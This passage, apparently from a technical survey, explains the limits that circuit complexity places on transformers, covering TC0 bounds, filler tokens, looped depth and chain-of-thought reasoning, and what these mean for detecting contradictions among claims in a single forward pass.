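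Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also prove that a machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any n. This is possible because the circuit repeats the same few blocks for every layer, position and pair of positions. The proof adds unused gates so that blocks of the same kind have the same size. The machine can then calculate any gate's number from a few counters, without storing the circuit.

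Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, strengthened this result. They show that a machine can find out in time proportional to log n what kind of gate has a given number, or whether one gate feeds into another. Earlier work had established that the problems with TC0 circuits of this kind are exactly those that a sentence of *first-order logic with majority quantifiers* can express. In this logic, variables stand for positions in the text. A sentence can state which token is at a position, compare positions, and use "every", "some" and "at least half", written M. For example, the sentence

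Mi. a(i) ∧ Mj. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

states that at least half of the tokens are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a. It is true of aaaabbbb and false of aaabbbbb.

For every log-precision transformer that answers yes or no, there is a fixed sentence of this logic that is true of exactly the texts, of any length, for which the transformer answers yes. One forward pass is therefore a form of model checking, the easier task described at the end of the previous section. The known world is the text itself, given as which token is at each position, and the transformer checks the fixed sentence against it. For such a transformer to judge consistency in one pass, there would have to be a fixed sentence of this logic that is true of exactly the texts whose claims can all be true together.

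It also follows that a single division can replace the whole computation, because integer division is one of the hardest problems in the class. For any text, simple first-order formulas define two integers, and one particular bit of their quotient is the transformer's answer.

### Precision, attention and width

In practice, the numbers in a network have a fixed number of bits, often 16, however long the text is. Strictly speaking, this makes the network weaker than one with log precision. Attention weights sum to 1, and a fixed format has a smallest positive number, so only a limited number of weights can differ from zero. If a position spreads its attention evenly over a long enough text, every weight rounds to zero. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, this happens beyond about 67 million tokens in the common float16 format and beyond about 2,000 in an 8-bit format. A 16-bit network can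 therefore average over any text of ordinary length, so log precision describes it better than constant precision does.

For constant precision, London and Kanade (2025) prove an upper bound of AC0 in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. Their proof assumes that a sum too large for the number format stays at the largest value the format allows. If it wrapped around to the other end of the range instead, the network could use the overflow to compute remainders. These include parity, the remainder after division by two, which is outside AC0, so the bound would fail. They also consider quantization, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. If only the weights have constant precision, and the values computed during the pass keep log precision, the bound remains TC0.

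The bound still holds when each number has polynomially many bits, as Chiang (2024) shows in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*. That much precision would make the tables in the earlier proof far too large, so he replaces them with TC0 circuits for multiplication and division, and computes exponentials from the first terms of a power series. For averaging hard attention, he needs no rounding if the weights are fractions and the network omits layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors. Adding n fractions can make the numerators and denominators up to about n times as long, but over L layers their length grows only as n^L, which is a polynomial.

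Chiang also shows that softmax transformers computing with exact real numbers stay within TC0, provided that their outputs for yes and no answers always differ by at least 2^(−n^k) for some fixed k. Such a network could exceed TC0 only if its answers depended on even smaller differences.

| Attention | Precision | Upper bound | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Unlimited | AC0 | Hao and colleagues |
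| Softmax | Constant | AC0 | London and Kanade |
| Softmax | Logarithmic | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | Polynomial | TC0 | Chiang |
| Averaging hard | Exact fractions, no layer normalization | TC0 | Chiang |

### Filler tokens

These are all upper bounds, and an ordinary transformer may not reach them. Attention compares n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or even n^10 gates. *Padding* lets the network do more computation by adding blank tokens, also called *pause tokens*, after the text. These tokens, which can be as simple as a row of dots, carry no information, but the network still computes a vector at each one.

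London and Kanade use filler tokens to simulate a circuit. They assign one token to every gate and every wire, and encode the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark the tokens' positions. Two transformer layers simulate each circuit layer. In the first, each wire token copies the value of the gate or input bit where the wire begins. In the second, each gate token averages the values of its incoming wires and compares the result with a threshold. With polynomially many filler tokens, log-precision transformers can therefore solve every problem in TC0, and constant-precision ones every problem in AC0. Given the upper bounds, each kind of padded transformer can solve exactly the problems in its class.

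London and Kanade's construction may use a different network for each input length, as long as a machine with logarithmic memory can generate them all. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, obtain the TC0 result with a single network for all lengths, using averaging hard attention. They start from a sentence of majority logic and use one filler token for each way of assigning text positions to its variables. For k variables and a text of n tokens, this takes n^k filler tokens, so three variables and 100 tokens would require a million. The layers evaluate the sentence from the inside out. To evaluate "some i", for example, a filler token attends to all filler tokens whose assignments match its own on every variable except i, and checks whether their average truth value is above zero.

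Padding adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. The filler tokens are known in advance, so the transformer can process them all in the same pass, whereas a chain of thought requires further passes.

Most details of a padded transformer don't affect what it can compute. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) varies the type of attention, the precision, and the *width*, which is the length of the vector at each position. It requires only that each vector has at least about log n bits in total, the number needed to tell n positions apart. For a million positions, that means 20 bits, which could be twenty one-bit numbers or one 20-bit number. If the width grows with the input while the precision stays constant, the transformer matches AC0. If the precision grows, it matches TC0, because a single number can then hold a count of the whole input.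 These results are the same for softmax and averaging hard attention, and greater width and precision beyond log n don't change them. Depth is the only other property that matters. Letting the number of layers grow with the input, for instance by running the same layers repeatedly, takes the transformer into larger classes.

Proving that padding adds power is harder. London and Kanade prove that it does for constant precision, at least if each input length may have its own network. Circuits of size n^K, for some fixed K, can simulate a transformer without padding, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. Nobody has a proof for log precision, because the known lower bounds for TC0 are too weak. The best show that some problems need slightly more than n wires, but a circuit that simulates attention has at least n². Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded transformers of realistic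 width cannot solve every problem in their class. Much greater width might make up for the lack of padding. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that unpadded log-precision transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their width may grow polynomially with input length, but Svete and colleagues describe the extent of this trade-off between width and padding as open.

London and Kanade also tested whether transformers can learn to use filler tokens. They trained small two-layer transformers to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. Without filler tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. With as many filler tokens as bits, the networks did much better on long strings. One reason is that every filler token can attend to all the bits, whereas without them only the last position can. But training worked only with hints. At the j-th filler token, the networks were trained to predict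 whether the string contained at least j ones, which is the first step of the standard parity circuit. Networks trained on the final answer alone never did better than chance, with or without filler tokens.

### Pairs and triples

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study two problems that show how an ordinary transformer could fall short of its upper bound. The input to both is a list of N whole numbers. In *Match2*, the network must decide for each number whether adding another number from the list gives a multiple of M. In *Match3*, it must decide whether adding two others does. If M is 12, the numbers 5 and 7 form a pair, and 3, 4 and 5 form a triple, although no two of those three form a pair. A contradiction between two claims resembles a matching pair, and a contradiction among three claims that are compatible two at a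 time resembles a matching triple.

A single attention head can solve Match2. One way is to place the numbers around a clock face with M hours and choose the queries and keys so that the score for x and y is the cosine of the angle for x + y. The score is highest exactly when x + y is a multiple of M. If the network multiplies all scores by a large factor, almost all the attention goes to matching numbers. If there is no match, the attention goes to an extra token whose score is slightly lower than a match's.

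This does not work for triples, because an attention score depends on only two positions. Sanford and colleagues prove that one layer cannot solve Match3 unless the number of heads or the length of their vectors grows as a power of N. In the proof, two people each hold half of the list. The output of an attention head is a ratio of two sums over all positions, so they can compute it by adding up their own halves and exchanging a few numbers per head. But they may have to exchange a number of bits roughly proportional to N to find out whether one of the first person's numbers and one of the second's complete a triple. A layer with few heads and short vectors therefore cannot always give the right answer, even if the networks that process each position separately can compute anything. For comparison, the largest version of GPT-3 read up to 2,048 tokens, and its heads used vectors of length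 128.

The theorem covers only one layer, and real models have many. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that adding layers does not help unless the number of layers or some other measure of the network's size grows as a power of N. They also expect problems that depend purely on triples to be rare in language, because text usually contains clues about what belongs together. They prove that transformers can efficiently solve versions of Match3 in which the numbers come with such clues, or in which the members of a triple are close together.

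Claims about events often contain clues of this kind. For example, "Ann arrived before Ben" and "Ben arrived before Carl" share a name. If no other claim mentions Ben, one layer can use the name to link the two, and the next can search for a claim that Carl arrived before Ann, so both steps match only pairs. But if hundreds of claims mention Ben, the shared name leaves hundreds of candidates, and the problem becomes more like Match3.

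A transformer could solve Match3 itself with filler tokens. Each token could represent a pair of numbers, compute their sum, and search the list for a third number that completes the triple. For a list of 100 numbers, this takes about 5,000 filler tokens and a few layers. A circuit can also solve Match3 by checking every triple in parallel, without any majority gates, if M grows only polynomially with N. Match3 is therefore in AC0, well below the upper bound for log-precision transformers. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary transformer without filler tokens cannot solve it on long lists.

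## Which contradictions are out of reach of a single pass, and how firm is that result?

If checking consistency for some form of claim is complete for a class larger than TC0, no fixed-depth transformer with log precision can give the right verdict in one forward pass on every text made of such claims. This follows from the TC0 bound on one forward pass and the classification of claims by difficulty.

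The argument is the same as for the five cups in the first section. Checking before/after claims is NL-complete. If some transformer always judged them correctly, TC0 circuits could too. An AC0 circuit can translate any other NL problem into such claims, and feeding its output into the TC0 circuits gives a combined circuit that still has constant depth and polynomial size. TC0 would therefore contain all of NL. If TC0 and NL are different, no such transformer exists.

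Every transformer must then fail at infinitely many input lengths. If one failed at only finitely many, circuits could solve the problem at every length by using a table of answers for those lengths and imitating the transformer at all others. The corollary does not establish whether the transformer misses contradictions or reports ones that do not exist.

| Form of the claims | Complete for | What the corollary assumes |
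|---|---|---|
| Plain assertions and denials | None of these classes (in AC0) | The corollary does not apply |
| A story of five cups, told in order | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Same/different claims about a yes/no question | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Before/after claims, two-option clauses | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Parity claims on three or more variables | parity-L | TC0 ≠ parity-L |
| If-then rules with one conclusion (Horn clauses) | P | TC0 ≠ P |
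| General clauses | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |
| English sentences with both relative clauses and transitive verbs | EXPTIME | Nothing |
| The same with pronouns | NEXPTIME | Nothing |
| Full first-order sentences | Undecidable | Nothing |

The story of five cups is the shuffling puzzle from the first section, written as a set of claims. The text gives the starting order of the cups, lists the shuffles in order, and ends with the claim that every cup is back in its place. These claims are consistent exactly when the shuffles cancel out.

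A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would establish every conditional row, because NC1 contains TC0 and is contained in all the other classes up to NP. A proof that TC0 ≠ NP would establish only the row for general clauses, but that assumption is the safest, since it is false only if all the classes from TC0 to NP are the same. The corollary is least certain for stories about cups, where it depends on TC0 ≠ NC1.

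The results in the last three rows hold without any assumption. A forward pass takonly polynomial time, and no polynomial-time program can correctly detect contradictions in every set of sentences that combine relative clauses with transitive verbs, such as "every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician". This limit is therefore not specific to transformers.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) made the conditional argument for two-option clauses and Horn clauses in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, to explain why language models fail at logic puzzles and other tasks that combine many elementary steps. Their argument assumes that L ≠ NL, a claim about memory. With the TC0 bound, the argument for two-option clauses needs only the weaker premise that TC0 ≠ NL, which could be true even if L = NL.

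### What researchers have proved without conjectures

Some simplified transformers, such as those whose attention selects a single position, stay within AC0. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity, which is in NC1. So no problem that is complete for NC1 or a larger class in the table is in AC0, and for these networks the corollary holds unconditionally in every row but the first. But these networks do not closely resemble real transformers. Peng and colleagues observe that the early proofs about parity seem to apply only to unrealistically large inputs, and that other researchers have found transformers that compute parity reliably for all practical purposes.

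They prove a different kind of limit for one layer of ordinary softmax attention, which concerns questions that need two lookups. For example, a text might name the mother of each of n people and the profession of each of n women, then ask for the profession of John's mother. Contradictions can depend on the same two lookups. "John's mother is Helen", "Helen is a doctor" and "John's mother is not a doctor" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

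In the proof, Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier has the question about John. Grace and Faye may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Suppose a single layer could answer the question. As in the proof for Match3, Faye can then add up her own part of the two sums in each attention head and send the results. For vectors of length d and numbers of p bits, that takes (d + 1)p bits per head, or H(d + 1)p bits for H heads. With n possible professions, Faye could have any of nⁿ lists. If she sends fewer than n log₂ n bits, two different lists must lead to the same message. These lists disagree about at least one woman, and if she is John's mother, Xavier cannot know the answer. The layer therefore fails if

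H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

If R is the difference between the two sides, the layer answers wrongly with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n) over random lists and questions. A layer with 100 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers can pass on 206,400 bits. The theorem applies to this layer from about 15,000 people, and at 30,000 people the layer must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

The bound is somewhat weaker for judging consistency, because the answer is a single bit. If Faye's list records only whether each woman is a doctor, there are 2ⁿ possible lists, and by the same argument she must send at least n bits. The layer in the example would fail only with more than 206,400 women. These limits apply to a single layer, and a network with a few more can look up the mother in one layer and her profession in a later one.

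Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional bound for several layers. Their problem is a chain of L lookups in which each result determines where to look next. The text presents the tables in reverse, starting with the one for the last lookup, and puts the question at the end. In a model that writes text, a position cannot attend to later ones, so the network has to process the last table before it has any information about which entry matters. The theorem states that a network of L layers fails on texts of n tokens if

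Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

while L + 1 layers are enough even for a very small network.

The exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. With 100 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, the bound applies to one layer only once a text reaches about 10^85 tokens, and to two layers only at about 10^1360. The result therefore describes growth as texts get longer and does not apply to any text that could exist. It also concerns computing the value at the end of the chain, not deciding whether a text is consistent. Constant-depth circuits can follow any fixed number of lookups, so the theorem shows a weakness of narrow networks that read in one direction and does not separate TC0 from any other complexity class.

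The proof depends on each position being unable to attend to later text. If every position could attend to the whole text, a number of layers proportional to log L would solve the same problem. Chen and colleagues show that a comparable lower bound for such networks would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits, which are built from gates that generalize majority gates.

Threshold circuits without negation are easier to analyse. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) recall classical proofs that such circuits need exponential size to evaluate some trees of alternating AND and OR gates if they are one level shallower than the tree. But transformers have negative weights, and circuits with negation can evaluate the same trees at much lower depth.

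### The status of the conjectures

Nobody has proved that NP, or satisfiability in particular, lies outside TC0, even for uniform circuits. The corollary needs only the uniform case, because the circuits that simulate transformers are uniform. Uniform TC0 lies inside L, which is provably smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Eric Allender proved in the 1990s that uniform TC0 circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent, a sum over all ways of matching the rows of a matrix with its columns. For non-uniform circuits, theorists cannot yet rule out that TC0 contains all of NEXPTIME.

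One way to make progress would be to find a satisfiability algorithm for threshold circuits that is slightly faster than exhaustive search. *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, explains that such an algorithm for circuits of depth three would prove that a class somewhat larger than NP is not contained in TC0. When the catalogue's editors last checked the entry in August 2026, no such algorithm was known for polynomial-size circuits of that depth.

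*TC0 wires*, checked in the same month, describes how close the known bounds come to separating TC0 from NC1. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that threshold circuits of depth d need at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits, with c about 2.41. At depth 10 with a million inputs, that is only 0.2% more wires than inputs. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow if a bound of the same form held for an NC1-complete problem for every c above 1. With c = 1.1, that bound would require about 200 times as many wires as inputs at the same depth and input size.

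A known barrier makes the gap between 2.41 and 1 hard to close, even though it looks small. Many lower-bound proofs find a property that most functions have, that a computer can test for efficiently, and that no function with small circuits has. TC0 probably contains functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones. If so, no property of this kind can exclude TC0, and a proof needs another approach. Liu and colleagues still described the separation of TC0 from NC1 as open in March 2026, and no proof had appeared by early December.

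Two results from the autumn of 2026 are related to these assumptions but don't settle them. One, the proof that VP ≠ VNP, shows that the permanent needs algebraic circuits of more than polynomial size. An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply numbers, while a Boolean circuit can also manipulate their individual bits, so a Boolean circuit of polynomial size might still compute the permanent. Computational Complexity gives an example of how much the two kinds of circuit can differ. Deciding whether a two-level circuit of AND and OR gates ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, but a randomized algorithm can quickly decide whether an algebraic circuit of the kind VP allows computes a nonzero polynomial. The Boolean counterpart of the new theorem remains unproved, and even that would concern counting the solutions to NP problems, not deciding whether a solution exists.

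The exponential time hypothesis is different, because it was an assumption of the same general kind and it turned out to be false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm checks clauses with a fixed maximum number of options about n statements in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

times a polynomial in the size of the input. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which the hypothesis ruled out. Any theorem that assumes the hypothesis loses its premise. A proof that a model needs a certain number of reasoning steps to check general clauses, for instance, would now need a new argument if it relied on the hypothesis. The conclusion of such a theorem may still be true. The algorithm also gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating them into clauses adds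 too many variables.

The corollary does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). A fast sequential algorithm does not provide a constant-depth circuit, and an algorithm that still takes more than polynomial time does not refute P ≠ NP or TC0 ≠ NP. The algorithm would not help in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

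Experts disagree about how soon the remaining questions will be settled. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". OpenAI had just proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. A week later Fortnow repeated in Computational Complexity that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by humans or machines. Both believe that P ≠ NP, which is the only assumption behind the row for general clauses.

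Even if one of the assumptions were false, transformers might still be unable to do the corresponding check. TC0 might contain NL only through circuits with n^100 gates, which no real network could imitate. The transformer might also lack the filler tokens it would need to solve every problem in TC0.

### Texts of limited length

The corollary concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas real models process texts only up to some maximum length. This objection is largely correct for claims that form paths. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can follow such paths if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

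They use *looped* transformers, also called universal transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. Such a network has s layers at the start, a block of r layers that it repeats, and t layers at the end. If it repeats the block log₂ n times, rounded up, its depth is

s + r⌈log₂ n⌉ + t.

The weights do not depend on the input length n, so one network handles every length by looping more times on longer inputs. Its depth therefore grows with n, and the TC0 bound does not apply. For any particular length, writing out the loops as separate layers gives an ordinary fixed-depth transformer that works up to that length.

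The depth can be logarithmic because each round can double the length of the paths the network has recorded. For before/after claims, the network first records every pair of events that a claim puts in order. In the next round, if it has recorded that Ann arrived before Ben and that Ben arrived before Carl, it also records that Ann arrived before Carl. Later rounds join longer paths in the same way, so k rounds cover every chain of up to 2^k claims. The set is inconsistent exactly when some event is eventually recorded as coming before itself.

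Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to decide whether two points are connected in a network of up to 128 points, and that 80 layers are enough for up to 2.1 billion. Both figures fit the formula 18 + 2 log₂ n, where n is the number of points, which also gives 38 layers for 1,024 events and 58 for about a million. Two-option clauses need one point for each statement and one for its denial, so 32 layers can handle clauses about 64 people. Same/different claims also need two points per person, one for each possible answer, so 32 layers can handle 64 people there too.

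Depth alone does not prevent a large model from detecting before/after contradictions in a single pass over a text of ordinary length, but limited width might. The doubling procedure considers every possible intermediate event for every pair, about two million combinations for 128 events, and a network without filler tokens may not have room for them all. Even if suitable weights exist, a model may not have learned them. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on regular languages, a family of problems that includes the five cups, and found that the depth the transformers needed grew with the logarithm of the input length, as the theory predicts. With the depth fixed, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in that length.

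Looping does not help in the same way with Horn clauses, because no known method shortens every sequence of rules to a logarithmic number of rounds. Such a method would mean that every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size, which most theorists doubt. The obvious procedure takes one round for each link in the longest chain of rules, so it would need at least 1,000 layers for a chain of 1,000 rules.

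For general clauses, the obstacle is the size of the circuit rather than its depth. A shallow circuit can check any set of them by testing every combination of truth values in parallel. Ten statements have 1,024 combinations, which a large network could plausibly test at once, but 40 statements have about a trillion. Some sets have a structure that lets a network avoid testing every combination. However, a looped transformer with a logarithmic number of rounds still runs in polynomial time, so it cannot check every set of general clauses unless P = NP.

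### Are the hard cases rare?

The corollary also doesn't rule out a transformer that errs on only one text in a billion. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility by measuring a task by its *ceiling*, the best accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on inputs drawn from a given distribution. The ceiling also limits the accuracy of a transformer that answers in one pass, or in any fixed number of passes.

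They distinguish three degrees of difficulty. A task is *inherently serial*, the degree the corollary establishes, if no family of shallow circuits solves every input. It is *average-case serial* if the best accuracy of shallow circuits stays below 100% by some fixed margin as inputs grow, and *maximally serial* if they do no better than guessing. On a task that is only inherently serial, their accuracy may approach 100%, and a model could then answer almost every question without reasoning.

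Claims that put two randomly chosen events in order are nearly as easy to check as that. If there are clearly fewer claims than events, any cycles are almost always short, and a constant-depth circuit can search for all cycles up to some fixed length. If there are clearly more claims than events, a cycle is almost certain to exist, so the circuit can answer "inconsistent". The correct answer depends on long paths only when the two numbers are close.

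With the cups, however, no single pass can do noticeably better than a coin toss on long random stories, provided that TC0 differs from NC1 even for circuits without uniformity. Suppose that every text claims the cups are back in place, but the random shuffles return every cup in only half of the texts and leave the cups in one particular wrong order in the other half. If a shallow circuit could tell the two kinds apart slightly better than by guessing, it could be used to judge any such story, however unusual, by first disguising it as a random one. The disguise inserts a random shuffle, followed by the one that undoes it, between each two shuffles of the story, then merges neighbouring shuffles. The result looks like a random story but has the same ending. A larger circuit could make many disguised copies in parallel, run the first circuit on each, and use majority gates to count how often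 it answers "consistent". The count would reveal which kind of story it was, which would put an NC1-complete problem in TC0 and contradict the assumption.

He, Fan and colleagues rely on a related 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola. In their task, a model must name the final order after a series of random shuffles drawn from a set of 60, so a guess is right one time in 60. They trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 shuffles. Without written reasoning, accuracy stayed high on short sequences and fell to chance on long ones. Networks with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences, as the argument about logarithmic depth would suggest. Open-weight reasoning models that received the puzzle in words also fell to chance when the experimenters removed their reasoning.

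For most tasks, nobody knows the highest score a transformer could reach in a single pass. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, removing the reasoning lowered open models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. But the scores without reasoning are only a lower bound on that maximum, because a better-trained model might score higher in one pass.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a trained transformer can fall short of what one pass can compute. They arranged random yes/no votes in groups of three, took the majority in each group, grouped those results in threes, and repeated this until one result remained. Four-layer transformers learned to predict the final result with 79.7% accuracy for 27 votes and 68.4% for 729. A much simpler network that received only the share of yes votes did equally well, so the transformers had probably learned to count votes and ignore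 the groups. When transformers were also trained on the intermediate results, they became nearly perfect on 27 and 81 votes. The earlier mistakes at those sizes therefore came from how the transformers had learned the task, not from a limit on what one pass can compute.

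## Does writing out the reasoning remove the limit?

Writing out the reasoning removes the limit for every kind of claim that an algorithm can check for contradictions in polynomial time, if the model can write enough tokens. It does not remove the limit for general clauses unless P = NP.

In a network of 80 layers, a result that first appears at layer 80 comes too late for the same pass to use it. If the network writes that result down as a token, the next pass can read it at the first layer and use all 80 layers to build on it, which a filler token would not allow. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe writing the result down as resetting its depth to zero.

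Li and colleagues tested this on long series of shuffles of five objects. They trained some transformers to write the arrangement after each shuffle and read it back. Others had to predict the same arrangements during training but could not read their own predictions. Both groups received the same information about the intermediate steps, but only the first solved the task well. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions.

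### What a chain of a given length can compute

Let n be the length of the input and t the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out what log-precision transformers can compute as t grows.

If t grows only as the logarithm of n, the chain adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal show that such a model stays within L, and Li and colleagues show that it stays within TC0 if its numbers have a fixed number of digits after the point. The second proof uses a circuit that tries every possible chain in parallel. If the input has a million tokens and the chain has 20 bits, there are about a million possible chains. The circuit tests whether the network would have written every bit of each chain given the bits before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer.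 This multiplies the circuit's size by about a million but adds only a constant to its depth. A remark of a few words before the verdict therefore doesn't take a model past the one-pass limit.

With t proportional to n, the model can track the five cups. It writes the arrangement after each shuffle, so each pass only has to find the latest arrangement and the next shuffle and combine them. The same method works for any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states.

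The general result concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of an algorithm. A Turing machine moves a head along a tape, one cell at a time. At each step it reads a symbol, may replace it, and changes its internal state according to a fixed table of rules. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can imitate t steps of such a machine by writing t tokens. Each token records one step: the new state, the symbol written, and the direction of the move. The tape itself appears nowhere in the chain, so each pass has to reconstruct the symbol that is now under the head:

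1. An attention head averages all the moves so far, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. After i tokens this gives h/i, where h is the current cell.
2. The network turns this fraction into a vector that depends on h alone. It forms (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and scales it to length 1, which cancels the i. Layer normalization does the scaling.
3. Another head compares this vector with those of earlier steps. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 otherwise. For cells 3 and 4, for instance, it is 13/√170, or about 0.997. The head picks out the most recent step at the same cell and copies the symbol written there. If there was no such step, the cell still holds its original content.
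4. The small network at that position looks up the rule for this state and symbol, and the model writes the next token.

Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. The transformer runs n + t passes, each of which attends to up to n + t positions, so the simulation takes about (n + t)² small calculations. If t is polynomial in n, so is that number. Transformers that may write polynomially many tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

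The construction assumes averaging hard attention, a slightly generalized form of layer normalization, and positions that attend only to earlier positions and not to themselves. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention and log precision can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought can be as long as needed. Under all these theorems, suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

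Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. A transformer that writes T tokens can simulate a circuit with T gates of at most two inputs each, writing the value of one gate per token. The position vectors encode which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Constant precision is enough, but the network may differ for each input length, so the construction, like non-uniform circuits, covers some problems that no algorithm can solve.

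### Which claims come within reach

| Form of the claims | What the model can write | Length of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A story of five cups | The arrangement after each shuffle | Proportional to the number of shuffles |
| Same/different claims | A value for each person, passed along from claim to claim | Polynomial |
| Before/after claims | The events in an order that fits the claims | Polynomial |
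| Two-option clauses | What follows from each statement and from its denial | Polynomial |
| Parity claims | The equations left after removing each variable | Polynomial |
| If-then rules with one conclusion (Horn clauses) | Each new conclusion | Polynomial |
| General clauses | Assumptions, deductions and retreats | More than polynomial, if P ≠ NP |
| English sentences with both relative clauses and transitive verbs | A search through possible worlds | More than polynomial |
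| Full first-order sentences | A search for a proof of contradiction | No length is always enough |

Chain of thought helps most with Horn clauses. Looping the layers did not help much with them, but a model using chain of thought can handle a sequence of 1,000 rules by writing roughly 1,000 conclusions in turn.

If a chain of thought of polynomial length always led to the right verdict on general clauses, a computer could simulate the model and solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. This is impossible unless P = NP. The same argument rules out such a chain for English sentences with relative clauses and transitive verbs, without any unproven assumption.

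### Two hundred events

Suppose a text names 200 events and makes 1,000 claims such as "E17 came before E93". At two tokens per name, this is about 6,000 tokens. A model can check the claims by trying to list the events in order, each time adding one that no unlisted event precedes. If it gets stuck before listing all 200, every unlisted event comes after another unlisted event. Tracing these claims backwards must eventually lead to an event it has already passed, so the claims form a cycle and contradict each other.

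The model could write the following, at about four tokens per entry:

- for each event, how many claims place something before it (200 entries, 800 tokens);
- each removal (200 entries, 800 tokens);
- after a removal, the reduced count for every event that a claim places after the removed one (1,000 entries in all, 4,000 tokens).

The total is 5,600 tokens, slightly less than the length of the text. If there is a cycle, the chain stops early, and naming the events on the cycle takes at most 200 more entries.

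The same procedure can be written out at very different lengths. A network whose vectors have room for one number per event could find in a single pass all the events that still have another event before them, and its chain could be just the 200 names. A model that copied all the remaining claims after every removal would write about 100,000 claims, or 600,000 tokens.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a chain for the closely related question of whether a route exists in a network of one-way links. Its length is proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. For 1,000 links and 200 points, that product is about 7,600, close to the estimate for the events. Merrill and Sabharwal's general construction gives a much larger bound for the same question, on the order of the square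 of the text's length, or 36 million tokens for a text of 6,000.

By the formula in the previous section, a transformer with about 34 layers could check 200 events in one pass, without a chain. But that method considers eight million combinations of three events, whereas each entry in the chain depends on only a few earlier entries and claims. However, errors accumulate in the chain. If each of the 1,400 entries has an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole chain is correct only about a quarter of the time. At 99.99%, it is correct 87% of the time.

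### Searching on paper

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) constructs a transformer with seven layers and five attention heads per layer that checks general clauses by writing out a search. The transformer assumes that a statement is true or false, writes down what follows, and goes back to change an assumption when it finds a conflict.

Suppose the model has assumed that Ann and Ben both came. One clause reads "Ann did not come, or Ben did not, or Carl came", so the model writes that Carl came. Another clause reads "Ann did not come, or Ben did not, or Carl did not", and all three of its options are now false. The model writes a token that marks backtracking and continues with the assumption that Ben did not come.

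For p statements, the network represents each clause as a list of 2p zeros and ones, with a one for each of its options. A second list has a one for every option the current assumptions have not ruled out. The inner product of the two lists is the number of options the clause has left. If it is zero, there is a conflict, and if it is one, the remaining option must be true. An attention head can compare all clauses with the current assumptions at once, so the worst-case length of the chain depends only on the number of statements.

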